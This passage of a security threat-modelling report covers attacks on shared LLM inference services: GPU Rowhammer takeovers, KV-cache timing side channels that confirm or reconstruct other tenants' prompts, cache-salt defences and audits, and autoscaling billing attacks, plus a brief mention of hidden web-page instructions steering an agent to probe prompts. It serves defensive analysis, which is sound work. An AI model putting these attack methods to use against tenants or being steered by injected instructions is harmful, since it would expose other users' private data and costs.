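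Renting a whole server thus protects against other tenants who are present at the same time, but the tenant still has to trust everyone who had the server before. A tester with root on a rented server can check that the RShim link to the card is absent. The provider should also show that its clean-up between tenants rewrites the card's operating system and firmware.

Data in GPU memory can also remain after a tenant leaves. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that recovered images and language model output from data that previous programs had left there. The example provider should therefore include GPU memory when it checks handovers with planted identifiers.

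### How Rowhammer works

Rowhammer comes from the physics of memory chips, unlike the faults so far, which come from software or its configuration and can be fixed. A chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, with the cells arranged in rows. Accessing a row many times in quick succession makes charge leak from cells in neighbouring rows. The chip regularly refreshes every cell to restore its charge, but if enough leaks away first, the bit flips. An attacker can therefore change another tenant's data while accessing only its own memory.

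Modern chips have a defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also access decoy rows to overwhelm it. Another defence, error-correcting code (ECC), stores extra bits alongside the data. The ECC on NVIDIA's workstation cards can correct one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. If three bits flip, it may change the block to a wrong value without reporting a problem.

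Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for a decade before a University of Toronto team first demonstrated it on a separate GPU card, with GPUHammer in 2025. The team followed it with GPUBreach and GPUThor in 2026.

### GPUHammer and GPUBreach

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, attacked the GDDR6 graphics memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. They produced eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested, or 16 per gigabyte. In each of five image-recognition models, a single flip in the right bit of one weight made that weight enormous and reduced the model's accuracy by 56–80%.

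The attacker in GPUHammer runs its own code on the GPU, taking turns with the victim. It first searches its own memory for bits it can flip, then gets the victim's data placed there. The attack requires error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. In July 2025, NVIDIA published a notice that cited the researchers' finding that ECC stopped the attack and advised customers to enable it.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of flip to take control of the whole machine. The attack targeted page tables, the records that set which parts of the GPU's physical memory each program may use. A flip in one of the attacker's own records can make it point to another page table, which the attacker can then edit to gain access to all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data. The team stole secret keys from an encryption library and copied a language model's weights. They also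 changed one instruction in a mathematics library, which cut image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

GPUBreach then used the GPU to get root on the host computer. An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) is supposed to prevent this by limiting which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access. Two other teams had published GPU attacks that reached main memory only with the IOMMU off. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that it is off by default. GPUBreach succeeded with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver expects the GPU to write.

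GPUBreach still needed ECC to be off, which was realistic because Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. ECC can slow these cards by up to 10% and takes about 6% of their memory. For the example service, a 10% slowdown would add about one GPU to its usual ten, or $3 an hour. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) adds that tenants can often turn ECC off themselves, and that bit flips can also damage a KV cache. If several requests reuse the damaged block, one flip could affect all of them.

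### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

GPUThor made many more bits flip than earlier GPU attacks. Those attacks accessed the decoy rows as often as the rows next to the target, which wasted much of the available time. The Toronto team wanted to concentrate on the useful rows, but the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row when they come from the same group of threads. The team therefore spread the requests over different groups. They also found that the memory's built-in defence acts about once every 72 refresh intervals, much less often than researchers had assumed. Both helped the team access the useful rows up to 6.6 times as intensively as before.

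With ECC off, GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the four cards attacked, with the highest figure on the A5000. On the A6000, which both attacks used, the number rose from 16 with GPUHammer to about 114,000 with GPUThor, roughly 7,000 times as many. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the time for a complete takeover fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes, apparently with ECC off.

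So many flips sometimes put two or three in one protected block. Across the four cards, the team counted 387 double flips, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two triple flips, which it can miss altogether. They then repeated the attack with ECC on, using an A6000 of their own:

- **Outages.** About once an hour, ECC detected an error it couldn't correct. Each error stopped every job on the card until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues estimate that in a cloud this would cost about 5.5 hours of use a day.
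- **Takeover.** The attackers got root on the host. They needed about four days to find suitable flips and under two minutes for the attack itself.

With ECC enabled, the team demonstrated the takeover only on the A6000, and as the sole user of the machine, although The Next Web reported it on all four cards. One version used a triple flip and worked even with the IOMMU on. Another used double flips and needed the IOMMU off, because the GPU shuts down about 10 milliseconds after it detects such an error. Nobody has yet shown that a tenant in a commercial cloud can use GPUThor to take over another tenant's ECC-protected GPU. An attacker would probably have to keep or regain access to the same card for days, because the weak cells differ from card to card.

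Enabling ECC is still worthwhile because it corrects nearly all the bit flips and turns most of the others into visible crashes. But a threat model can no longer assume that ECC fully protects these cards from bit flips.

### NVIDIA's new advice and server GPUs

NVIDIA issued a new notice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, summarises it as a recommendation to combine ECC with a working IOMMU, monitor memory errors and review how users share GPUs. NVIDIA also recommends its data-centre products where customers need more assurance. The problem is in the hardware, so a driver update can't fully fix it. According to the notice, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. It is safer to assume that an IOMMU only limits the takeover, since the version of GPUThor that used a triple flip bypassed one.

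No one has shown bit flips on a server GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in NVIDIA's most powerful AI processors. The GPUHammer website reports none on an A100. GPUThor produced none on an A30 or on several other cards, including the A10, L4 and L40. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA tested the same patterns and found none on cards with HBM2e or GDDR6X memory.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that HBM is immune. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips did flip, after about 20,000 accesses to a row. Built-in defences may prevent flips on real cards, but GPUThor evaded such a defence. The A100 and later server GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which would reduce outages. However, their main ECC has the same weakness against triple flips, so a method that produced them could still lead to a takeover. TechSpot's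 *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that Hopper and Blackwell, two newer generations of NVIDIA processors, automatically use additional error correction inside the memory chip on cards that support it. Attacks on recent computer memory have overcome similar protection.

For a shared GPU, a tester should therefore record:

- the exact model and type of memory
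- whether ECC is on, and whether a tenant can turn it off
- whether the IOMMU is on and enforcing its limits
- whether tenants who can run their own code ever take turns on one GPU
- who receives an alert when corrected errors rise sharply

The alert can catch an attack early, but it isn't reliable. Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand, and a triple flip that ECC misses doesn't show up as an uncorrectable error. The researchers tested the A4000, A4500 and A5000 in a cloud that gave them no option to enable ECC, so a customer's only choice may be to rent a different card.

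The only parties who could attempt these attacks on the example service are the GPU cloud's other customers and the model developer, if its upload can include code. The service has 10 cards of a type on which nobody has produced bit flips, and it shares no GPU with outsiders, so it could reasonably rank Rowhammer below an out-of-date container toolkit.

### Comparing the levels of isolation

Providers can combine the arrangements below. The last, confidential computing, uses hardware to protect data from the provider's own system while a program is using it. Before sending any data, the customer can request attestation, a signed report of the machine's hardware and software.

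| Arrangement | What it stops | What it costs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared containers | Ordinary access to another tenant's files and programs | Least, since tenants share almost everything | One escape, such as through CVE-2025-23266, reaches every tenant on the host |
| A virtual machine for each tenant | Container escapes that stay inside the virtual machine | A separate system to run and patch for each tenant | Flaws in the hypervisor; shared networks; Rowhammer if tenants still share a GPU |
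| Partitioned GPUs | Direct access to another partition's memory, and competition for its path to memory | Suitable GPUs, and capacity that may sit idle in fixed partitions | Container and network attacks; time-slicing inside a partition; leaks through shared parts of the GPU |
| Dedicated nodes | Container escapes and Rowhammer attacks from simultaneous tenants | The whole server, busy or idle | Shared control planes, networks and monitoring; changes left by an earlier tenant |
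| Confidential computing | Reading of protected memory by the provider's staff or hypervisor | Supported hardware, and someone to check the attestation | Leaks between processor and GPU; outages; data that the software itself sends to logs |

Evidence on isolation is weakest for partitioned GPUs. GPUBreach left them out because partitioning is used mainly on server GPUs with HBM. Giving each partition a separate path to memory should make it harder for one tenant to attack another's memory rows, but the Toronto papers don't test this. They cite a 2023 study that reconstructed how the GPU caches address translations and then challenged the isolation of NVIDIA's partitions.

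Unlike the other entries in the table, confidential computing addresses attacks by the provider itself. The customer has to decide what to do when attestation fails. NVIDIA warns that some Hopper GPUs can fail attestation even though nobody has tampered with them, because a repair that permanently disables a faulty memory channel also changes the measurements that certain driver versions check. A customer who learns to ignore such failures would lose the benefit of the check.

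Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hospital firm's work keeps two of the example service's GPUs busy on average, and the GPU cloud rents out dedicated servers with eight GPUs each. Moving the firm to a dedicated server raises the bill from $6 to $24 an hour, an extra $432 a day or about $158,000 a year. If a leak of the firm's transcripts would cost $2 million and the server has no other benefits, it is worth the extra money only if it lowers the chance of a leak by at least about eight percentage points a year. Moving the firm's containers into their own virtual machine might remove much of the same risk for far less money, provided the GPU is not shared with outsiders.

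A dedicated server would also give the hospital firm its own running copy of the base model. The firm now shares copies with the reseller, and a single inference engine handles both tenants' prompts. Containers, virtual machines and GPU partitions isolate that engine as a whole, so they don't separate the two tenants inside it.

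## Checking isolation in the shared prompt cache

The hospital firm and the reseller share inference engines, so an analyst also has to check whether they share a KV cache. To do this, the analyst needs to know how the engine looks up cached text, what a tenant can observe when a lookup succeeds, and who decides which requests may share the cache.

### How the cache recognises a prompt

An engine stores the KV cache in blocks of a fixed size, usually 16 tokens in vLLM. It labels each block with a key computed by a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short value that practically no other text produces:

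key of the first block = H(its tokens)

key of each later block = H(key of the block before it, its tokens)

Because each key includes the previous one, the tenth block's key also depends on all the text in the first nine. The engine looks up a new prompt's keys in order and stops at the first one it doesn't have. A prompt that matches a cached one for the first 1,990 tokens can reuse 124 blocks, but one that differs at the fifth token can reuse none, even if every later token is the same.

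Nothing in the formula identifies the tenant. The same text produces the same keys whoever sends it, so one tenant's request can hit blocks that another tenant's request created.

*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured how much time a cache hit saves on a 7-billion-parameter model running on an NVIDIA A100. When 2,119 tokens of the prompt were already cached, the first token of the answer arrived after 33 milliseconds instead of 150. With 1,447 cached tokens, it arrived after 39 milliseconds instead of 104. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that this gap grows with the size of the model and the length of the shared text, and shrinks on faster GPUs. Some APIs report how many input tokens came from the cache, so an attacker may not need to measure response times.

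### Confirming a known text and reconstructing an unknown one

A cache hit shows that someone recently sent a prompt beginning with the same text. An attacker who already has the text can check for this with a single request. Reconstructing an unknown prompt is far harder, because the attacker has to guess a whole block correctly before seeing any hit. With 16-token blocks and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, Addagada puts the number of possible blocks at about 10^83.

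Templates remove most of this difficulty. If an application always puts the same words around an eight-digit account number, only 100 million candidates remain, or 10,000 if the attacker knows the first four digits. Suppose the hospital firm's prompts start with its standard instructions, followed by a patient number. An attacker who had the instructions and one patient's number could check whether the firm had recently processed that patient's consultation, without recovering any of the transcript. Larger blocks wouldn't help, because the attacker already knows everything in the block except the number.

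Probe results are less reliable when the attacker tests many candidates. Each probe puts its own text in the cache, so a second test of the same candidate hits whether or not the victim sent it. False alarms also add up. Sun and Xiao estimate that their attack mistakes a miss for a hit less than 0.61% of the time. If one candidate in 100 is really in the cache, a positive result is right at least 62% of the time, but if only one in 1,000 is, that lower bound falls to 14%. The attacker also can't tell from a hit which tenant sent the text.

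### Attacks from 2025 to 2026

PromptPeek, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, reconstructs prompts token by token. According to Sun and Xiao, it relies on engines that serve the request with the longest cached match first. The attacker sends a guess among dummy requests and checks whether its response arrives before theirs. Two other attacks from the same period, Early Bird and InputSnatch, measure the time to the first token instead. InputSnatch fills in the blanks of known templates and recovered the disease in 62% of its medical tests.

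In July 2025, Gu and colleagues published an audit that found caches shared between users on 7 of 17 commercial APIs. Providers then restricted sharing to a single customer's account. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI shares caches only within an organisation, and Anthropic only within a workspace, which is a subdivision of an organisation. vLLM added an optional cache salt after the timing leak was registered as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570, but vLLM still does not isolate users by default.

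Two attacks from 2026 extended the earlier methods. OptiLeak trains a model to make better guesses, and SpliceLeak attacks caches that reuse text from the middle of a prompt. Sun and Xiao, by contrast, ignored the response to the guess.

### How one hit moves the whole queue

Engines work in steps. In each step, the engine takes requests in order of arrival until it reaches a token budget (2,048 in the main experiments), processes them together and releases the results. If more work is waiting, it starts the next step immediately. A request that hits the cache uses less of the budget, so the requests behind it can be processed sooner. On an otherwise idle engine, a hit of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, which was the full time saved by the hit.

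An attacker can send short requests, called "listeners", before and after the probe. The listeners contain none of the victim's text. The engine releases results at the end of each step, so the attacker can see which listeners shared a step, and therefore whether the later ones moved to an earlier step. Counting steps is less sensitive to random delays than measuring milliseconds. For a hit of a single 16-token block on an idle engine, the listeners gave an advantage of 0.987, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty, compared with 0.07 from the probe's own response time.

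Sun and Xiao then added realistic traffic by replaying conversations recorded on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2023. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one copy of vLLM and one L40S GPU. At up to half the engine's capacity, between two and three requests a second, a single probe detected texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. In a first run, the advantage had been as low as 0.50 on the shortest texts because of a flaw in how the researchers arranged the listeners. They fixed the design before collecting new data, then repeated the run with every setting frozen, so they probably didn't just tune the attack to one set of results.

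The attack becomes less reliable when several copies of the engine share the work. These are the results at a quarter and half of capacity:

| Deployment | 1,024-token text | 4,096-token text |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Two copies; the router prefers the one with the text in its cache | 0.87–0.88 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Four copies with the same routing | 0.60–0.71 | 0.90–0.98 |
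| Two copies in rotation, with a probe sent to each | 0.74–0.75 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Four copies in rotation, with a probe sent to each | 0.34–0.41 | 0.62–0.74 |

With four copies in rotation and only one probe, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.11. However, rotation makes honest users' requests miss the cache just as often.

Heavy traffic also limits the attack. At 75% of capacity, the advantage dropped to between 0.66 and 0.98, mostly because the engine had already removed the victim's text from the cache to make room. At 90% of capacity and above, the attacker's requests and everyone else's together overloaded the engine. Larger step budgets also make short texts harder to detect. On a newer GPU whose default budget is 8,192 tokens, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45.

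### Whether a busy server hides the signal

In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (September 2026), Abu Bakar reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The study added artificial traffic to a live vLLM server with real users and measured the gap in response times between cache hits and misses, relative to the usual variation in those times. Two artificial clients reduced this measure from 0.78 to 0.21, and adding more made no statistically detectable difference.

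A second measure was the chance that a randomly chosen miss takes longer than a randomly chosen hit, which is 50% if timing reveals nothing. It was 65% without artificial traffic, fell to 53% when that traffic overlapped the probes about 61% of the time, and rose to 57% when the overlap was nearly continuous. Abu Bakar suggests that intermittent traffic disturbs the comparison more than a steady load does, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

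The two studies don't conflict where they measured the same thing. Abu Bakar timed only the response to the probe itself, and Sun and Xiao also found that signal weak under load. For a 1,024-token text at a quarter or half of capacity, it gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. The advantage stayed high, at 0.79 or more, only for 4,096-token texts, which would have filled the context limit of Abu Bakar's server. The listeners kept working in the same traffic because the attacker counted steps.

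Abu Bakar's figures therefore help in judging an attacker who times individual responses, but they aren't a reason to dismiss the threat. Abu Bakar doesn't regard contention as a defence either, since an attacker can wait for a quiet period. Nobody has tried the listeners on that live server, so it is unknown how well they would work among its real users.

Large commercial services may not expose the listeners' signal. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) tested the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs with harmless random text. They sent one request with either a very long prompt or a 64-token prompt, and tried to tell which it was from the response times of short requests sent around it. The first request's own response time clearly showed the difference, with an advantage of 0.79 or more in the main runs. The requests sent just after it showed no measurable difference, and the upper limit on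 their advantage was at most 0.037. If a customer can't detect another customer's very long prompt, it probably can't detect the smaller time saving from a cache hit. The result covers only the models and routes tested. The example service has 10 GPUs and is much more like the laboratory set-up, so its provider should run the same test before relying on the result.

### What each defence hides

**Salt.** The simplest defence is a salt like vLLM's, which goes into the first key:

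key of the first block = H(salt, its tokens)

The chain carries the salt into every later key. Addagada's KVGov system derives the salt from the account's identity and a secret held on the server, so a tenant can't compute another tenant's salt. The salt separates accounts but not users within one account. It also doesn't work for a semantic cache, which returns stored answers to similar questions, because a salt doesn't make two questions less similar. The operator would have to give each tenant a separate index.

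Addagada also proposes adding the salt only where prompts start to differ, so that tenants can still share a common template. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing, but nobody has measured this in a working system. Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker could still tell whether someone had used the template. That may not matter for a public coding assistant's instructions, but it would matter for a template that only the hospital firm uses.

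**Selective sharing.** SafeKV keeps new text private until a detector judges it harmless. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks individual sensitive tokens and shares the rest, wherever they appear in the prompt. In one set of prompts built from retrieved documents, its detector marked only 0.2% of the text as sensitive, so tenants could share nearly all of it.

Both systems depend on the detector, but a harmless document can still reveal a private question. For example, a guide to a rare disease may be public, but the fact that the hospital firm's software has just looked it up is private. Sun and Xiao tested this kind of leak with an application that answers questions using Wikipedia passages. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question picked the retrieved passage from four candidates in 85% to 97% of cases.

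CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each block and flags it when a second tenant reuses it. From then on, other tenants' reuse stops at the flagged block. This should stop an attacker from extending a guess piece by piece, but the first reuse goes through as usual. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge this gap and estimate that an attacker could recover about 3% of prompts containing secrets on the first try. But an attacker needs only the first try to confirm a known text, which the listeners detected with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags leaked almost as much, because an attacker could tell where the victim's request had left one.

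The system also has a switch that turns isolation off when hits and misses take similar times, as they do on a busy server. It measures this by each request's own response time. The listeners still work when those times are similar, so the switch could turn isolation off while the cache is still readable. Sun and Xiao kept isolation on throughout their test, so they didn't measure this.

**Added noise.** Addagada tested several additions to the salt, including random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. In a simulation, these delays reduced the success of a PromptPeek-like attack to less than 1%. But the simulation assumed a gap of 45 milliseconds between a hit and a miss, while the gap on the A100 was 117 milliseconds. It also modelled PromptPeek as comparing response times rather than the order in which requests return. Against the listeners, the same noise left the attacker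 with an advantage of about 0.99 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more, because an attacker can average over many listeners. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle engine, Sun and Xiao had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the attack.

**Isonomy**, Sun and Xiao's own system, lets all requests use one cache but delays any response that benefited from another customer's text until it would have been ready after a cache miss. It also reports and bills the tokens as uncached. One version predicts the release time from the queue. The other reserves the skipped work's place in the queue and fills it with other requests' work where possible. In tests on up to eight GPUs, probes based on the timing of their own responses had an estimated advantage of at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection.

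Isonomy isn't meant to stop listeners, since the time it saves goes to other requests. It therefore suits only services that pass the test with long and short prompts. Models that send different tokens to different internal "experts" need extra care, because their running time depends on the content. Without a correction, Isonomy's second version leaked with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87 on one such model.

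The third column below gives the results reported by each system's designers, except for SafeKV, where it uses Abu Bakar's summary. The results use different baselines, so we can't use them to rank the systems by overhead.

| Defence | What tenants still share | Reported cost or benefit | What remains readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt per account | Nothing | About 1.3 microseconds per request, plus the lost reuse | Text from other users of the same account |
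| SafeKV | Text that a detector clears | 12% extra delay on one large model, down from 50% | Cleared text and the detector's mistakes |
| CachePrune | Tokens not marked sensitive | First token up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing | Unmarked text, including which document a prompt used |
| CacheSolidarity | Any text, until a second tenant reuses it | Up to 70% more reuse than isolating every user | The first reuse, and the flags |
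| Noise of 20 milliseconds | Everything | Success below 1% in one simulation | Nearly everything, through listeners |
| Isonomy, with predicted release times | Everything | About 98% of unprotected throughput; up to 0.25 seconds added to the slower responses | Hits that change other requests' timing |

### Why tenants can't keep the whole benefit

The defences that share text have a problem in common. If a tenant's answers arrive sooner because someone else sent the same text, the tenant can notice. Sun and Xiao turned this into a limit on how much a tenant can gain. Suppose k other accounts have sent a certain text, and no attacker can detect whether any one of them sent it with an advantage above ε. The proof replaces the text in those accounts with random text, one account at a time:

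1. Each replacement changes what the tenant observes by at most ε. If it changed more, the tenant could detect whether that account had sent the text.
2. After k replacements, nobody else has sent the text, so the tenant can't be benefiting from it.
3. Altogether, the tenant's observations have changed by at most kε.

If the benefit can vary over a range R, the tenant's average gain is therefore at most R × k × ε.

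In the example service, the hospital firm shares engines only with the reseller, so k = 1. Suppose the firm measures the time to the first token and counts anything over one second as one second, so that R is 1,000 milliseconds. With ε = 0.05, text that the reseller sent can save the firm at most 50 milliseconds on average. Limiting an attacker's chance of guessing one of 100 drug names to 2% required an ε of about 0.005, which lowers the maximum average saving to about 5 milliseconds. A 1,024-token hit saved 68 milliseconds in the laboratory, so with the smaller ε the firm could keep very little of that benefit.

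The limit is much looser for popular text. At ε = 0.05, kε reaches 1 when 20 accounts send the same instructions, so the bound rules out nothing. Sharing a coding assistant's published instructions among thousands of customers could save time while revealing little about any one customer. The result covers tenants who stay within the service's rate limits, and it holds however the provider schedules requests.

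At ε = 0, only the provider can benefit. Sun and Xiao show that it can do so in principle on one copy of the engine, if it releases every response exactly when it would have been ready without sharing between accounts. The provider saves computation, but the GPU has to sit idle or do work that never affects a customer. Nobody knows exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so the provider also has to add a safety margin to each step that might contain a hit. These margins can eventually add up to more time than the hits save.

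### Who should set the salt

The hospital firm and the reseller probably send little identical text, so the provider should give each account its own salt and accept losing a few cache hits. The reseller's customers are harder to isolate from one another, because the provider sees all of them as one account.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) found isolation failures at OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many companies' models, in tests from November and December 2025. The three model providers tested kept accounts separate when customers connected directly. Through OpenRouter's shared credentials, one customer's requests could hit another's cached text at all three. At Groq, every test request that reported a count hit the other customer's text, and at OpenAI 4.8% did. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

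In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that the problem extended beyond one company. The team, which includes both researchers behind the listener attack, connected five open-source gateways to OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and all five let customers who shared a credential read each other's cache. On OpenRouter, the team found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 models tested, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic.

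The reseller can't always solve this with more accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers buy additional organisations for themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace but limits each organisation to 100 workspaces, so a reseller with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace. OpenAI also accepts a "prompt cache key" with each request, but Fahey explains that the key only influences which server handles the request. Two customers with different keys can still end up on the same server and share its cache.

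Sun and Xiao recommend that the party that can tell tenants apart should define the boundaries between them in the cache. The reseller knows its customers, so it should send a separate value for each one, derived from the customer's login and not from anything the customer can type into a request. The provider should combine that value with the reseller's account identity before computing the salt. Otherwise, a tenant who learned another tenant's value could send it and join the other's cache. If a request arrives without a value, the provider should isolate it from all other requests, so that a mistake slows responses but doesn't compromise privacy.

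The hospital firm may want the same control within its own account, for example to separate two hospitals. Isonomy goes further and isolates every request unless the customer names a group. Sun and Xiao argue that AI agents make this necessary, because hidden instructions in a web page could lead an agent to probe other prompts from the same account.

How much reuse is lost by giving each customer a separate salt depends on how often the customer returns before its text leaves the cache. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the reseller puts the same 2,000 tokens of instructions in front of every prompt, and each of its 50 customers sends 20 requests while the text is in the cache. With one shared cache, the engine processes the instructions once for 1,000 requests and reuses 99.9% of those tokens. With separate salts, it processes them 50 times and still reuses 95%. If each customer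 sends only one request in that time, switching from a shared cache to separate salts reduces reuse of the instructions from 98% to zero.

Measured losses also vary with the traffic. In Sun and Xiao's tests, isolating accounts reduced throughput by 5.5% when customers mostly continued their own conversations, and by about 20% when they often used the same documents. If the reseller's instructions are public, the provider could apply each customer's salt only after them. When Sun and colleagues modelled this on 5,713 recorded requests, it raised costs by 1.7–2.5%. The reseller would need an engine that accepts a salt partway through a prompt, and vLLM's current option doesn't allow that.

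### Auditing the setting

A provider's statement that it "isolates customers" should be checked on the running service. Sun and colleagues use four requests from two accounts that the tester controls. The text must be new, random and long enough for the service to cache it (at least 1,024 tokens on some APIs). The tester reads the number of cached tokens reported with each answer:

| Request | If the accounts are isolated | If they share a cache |
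|---|---|---|
| Account A sends the text | 0 | 0 |
| Account B sends the same text | 0 | More than 0 |
| Account A sends it again | More than 0 | More than 0 |
| Account B sends an unrelated text | 0 | 0 |

The third request checks whether the cache was working. If it also reports zero, the test is inconclusive about isolation, because the cached text may have expired or the request may have gone to a different server.

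One test without a cache hit doesn't establish that the cache is isolated. At the 4.8% hit rate that Fahey found for OpenAI through OpenRouter, a single test would miss the sharing 95% of the time. If attempts were independent, a tester would need 61 for a 95% chance of at least one hit. Where the service doesn't report cached tokens, the tester has to compare response times. Fahey collected 250 pairs for each comparison and alternated expected hits with expected misses, so that changes in network traffic affected both equally. Fahey would have missed the sharing at OpenAI and Groq by using timing alone, so a tester should use reported token counts where available.

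The two accounts have to be on opposite sides of the boundary being tested. To check the reseller, the tester needs two of the reseller's customer accounts, since two accounts bought directly from the provider would test a different boundary. The tester should also repeat the requests on every route a prompt can take, including retries and the fallback used when a server fails. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the first gateway kept customers apart, but a second gateway behind it replaced their identities and let them share the cache.

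The hospital firm can run this audit without the provider's help by opening a second account. It should repeat the audit whenever the provider announces a new model, gateway or fallback region. It should also ask the provider how cache isolation is configured, because a test with two accounts can detect sharing but can't rule it out.

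## Modelling attacks on automatic scaling and metered billing

Tenants who can't read each other's prompts still share a pool of GPUs. The pool grows with demand, and anyone with an API key can create demand. An attacker can use this to run up a bill, make the service scale up and down repeatedly, or slow other tenants while new capacity starts. An attacker who can run code in the cloud can also use scaling to get that code placed on the same machine as a victim's workload.

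### The scaling loop

An autoscaler works in a loop:

1. It reads a metric, such as processor use, memory use, response time or the length of the request queue.
2. It compares the metric with a threshold and waits to see whether the excess lasts.
3. It orders new capacity, which takes time to start.
4. The new machines take a share of the requests, and the metric falls.
5. When demand drops, it waits through a cooldown before it removes machines.

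An attacker exploits the delays in automatic scaling. According to *Reconciling Strict SLOs with Low Cost under Fine-Grained Load Fluctuations* (2026), a new virtual machine often takes a minute or more to start. Autoscalers make decisions only every few tens of seconds, because faster decisions would start machines for bursts that end before the machines are ready. Loading a large model's weights can add several minutes to the startup time. Demand can change within a second, so an operator who wants fast answers during sudden bursts has to pay for spare capacity.

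Automatic scaling responds to a rise in a metric without checking why it rose. *DDoS Attacks in Cloud Computing* (2015), a survey of attacks that flood a service from many machines at once, notes that a virtual machine under attack keeps requesting resources as long as the provider has idle ones. It recommends separate checks on whether the usage is real.

For the arithmetic below, suppose the example service needs five minutes to start extra GPUs and keeps them for 20 minutes after demand falls.

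### Running up the bill

An attacker who holds the example service at its limit of 100 GPUs, instead of the usual 10, adds 90 × $3 × 24 = $6,480 a day to the provider's bill. Who pays depends on whose account the attacker uses. If the attacker uses its own account, it pays for the tokens, and the revenue may cover the extra GPUs. The provider pays if the attacker uses a free trial, while the tenant is billed if the attacker uses a stolen key.

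A stolen key also gives the provider an awkward incentive. Suppose the provider charges $6 for the tokens that one GPU produces in an hour. A thief who fills the extra 90 GPUs for a day creates a charge of $12,960. Running those GPUs costs the provider $6,480, so it earns $6,480 from the theft if the tenant has to pay and loses $6,480 if it waives the charge. A tenant should check whether its contract makes it liable for such charges, and who has to prove that the calls were fraudulent.

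### The Yo-Yo attack

Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides (2017), in *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms*, challenged the common belief that autoscaling turns a flood of traffic into a purely financial problem. Their Yo-Yo attack sends a burst of traffic until the service scales up, stops until it scales down, and then repeats. *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, a later study of the same attack, explains that it also hurts performance because each burst arrives after the service has scaled down, and new machines take time to start.

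In the example service, suppose each burst lasts 10 minutes and a new one begins every 40 minutes. The GPU cloud charges for the extra 90 GPUs from the moment the provider orders them until the cooldown ends, which is 30 minutes, or $135 per burst. With 36 bursts a day, the attack compares with a steady flood like this:

| | Steady flood | Yo-Yo attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack traffic per day | 24 hours | 6 hours |
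| Extra GPU bill per day | $6,480 | $4,860 |
| Extra bill per hour of attack traffic | $270 | $810 |
| Time other tenants spend waiting for new GPUs | 5 minutes | 3 hours |

The attacker does three times as much financial damage for each hour of traffic and also slows the service for three hours a day. Changing the cooldown reduces one harm but increases the other. A cooldown of 30 minutes or more would keep the extra GPUs running between bursts, so tenants would wait only once, but the bill would rise to the full $6,480. With a short cooldown, each burst costs less, but the attacker can send bursts more often.

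*Implementation of an approach to mitigate Yo-Yo attack in cloud auto-scaling mechanism*, a thesis that tested the attack on Amazon's cloud, also found slower service and higher costs. It describes the attack as harder to detect. This is plausible because traffic that stops every few minutes can look like ordinary variation. An operator can look for scaling events that recur at regular intervals.

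### Slowing other tenants

Attackers can also slow a language model service without waiting for it to scale. The cost of an answer grows with its length, so many attacks try to make the model write as much as possible. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, altered images so that models describing them produced up to 367 times as many tokens as usual once the researchers relaxed the length limits. Their attacker needs full access to the model's weights. Three other attacks have different requirements:

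| Attack | Access needed | Measured effect | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill and Squeeze (February 2026) | An API account, plus a rented GPU of the victim's type for preparation | Average wait for the first token rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds, 0.13 to 98 seconds and 0.08 to 5.3 seconds on three models | $0.67–0.95 in tokens per run |
| ThinkTrap (presented in February 2026) | An API account | Throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal on private servers | From about $0.02 to $0.44 to find a prompt, then the price of the answers |
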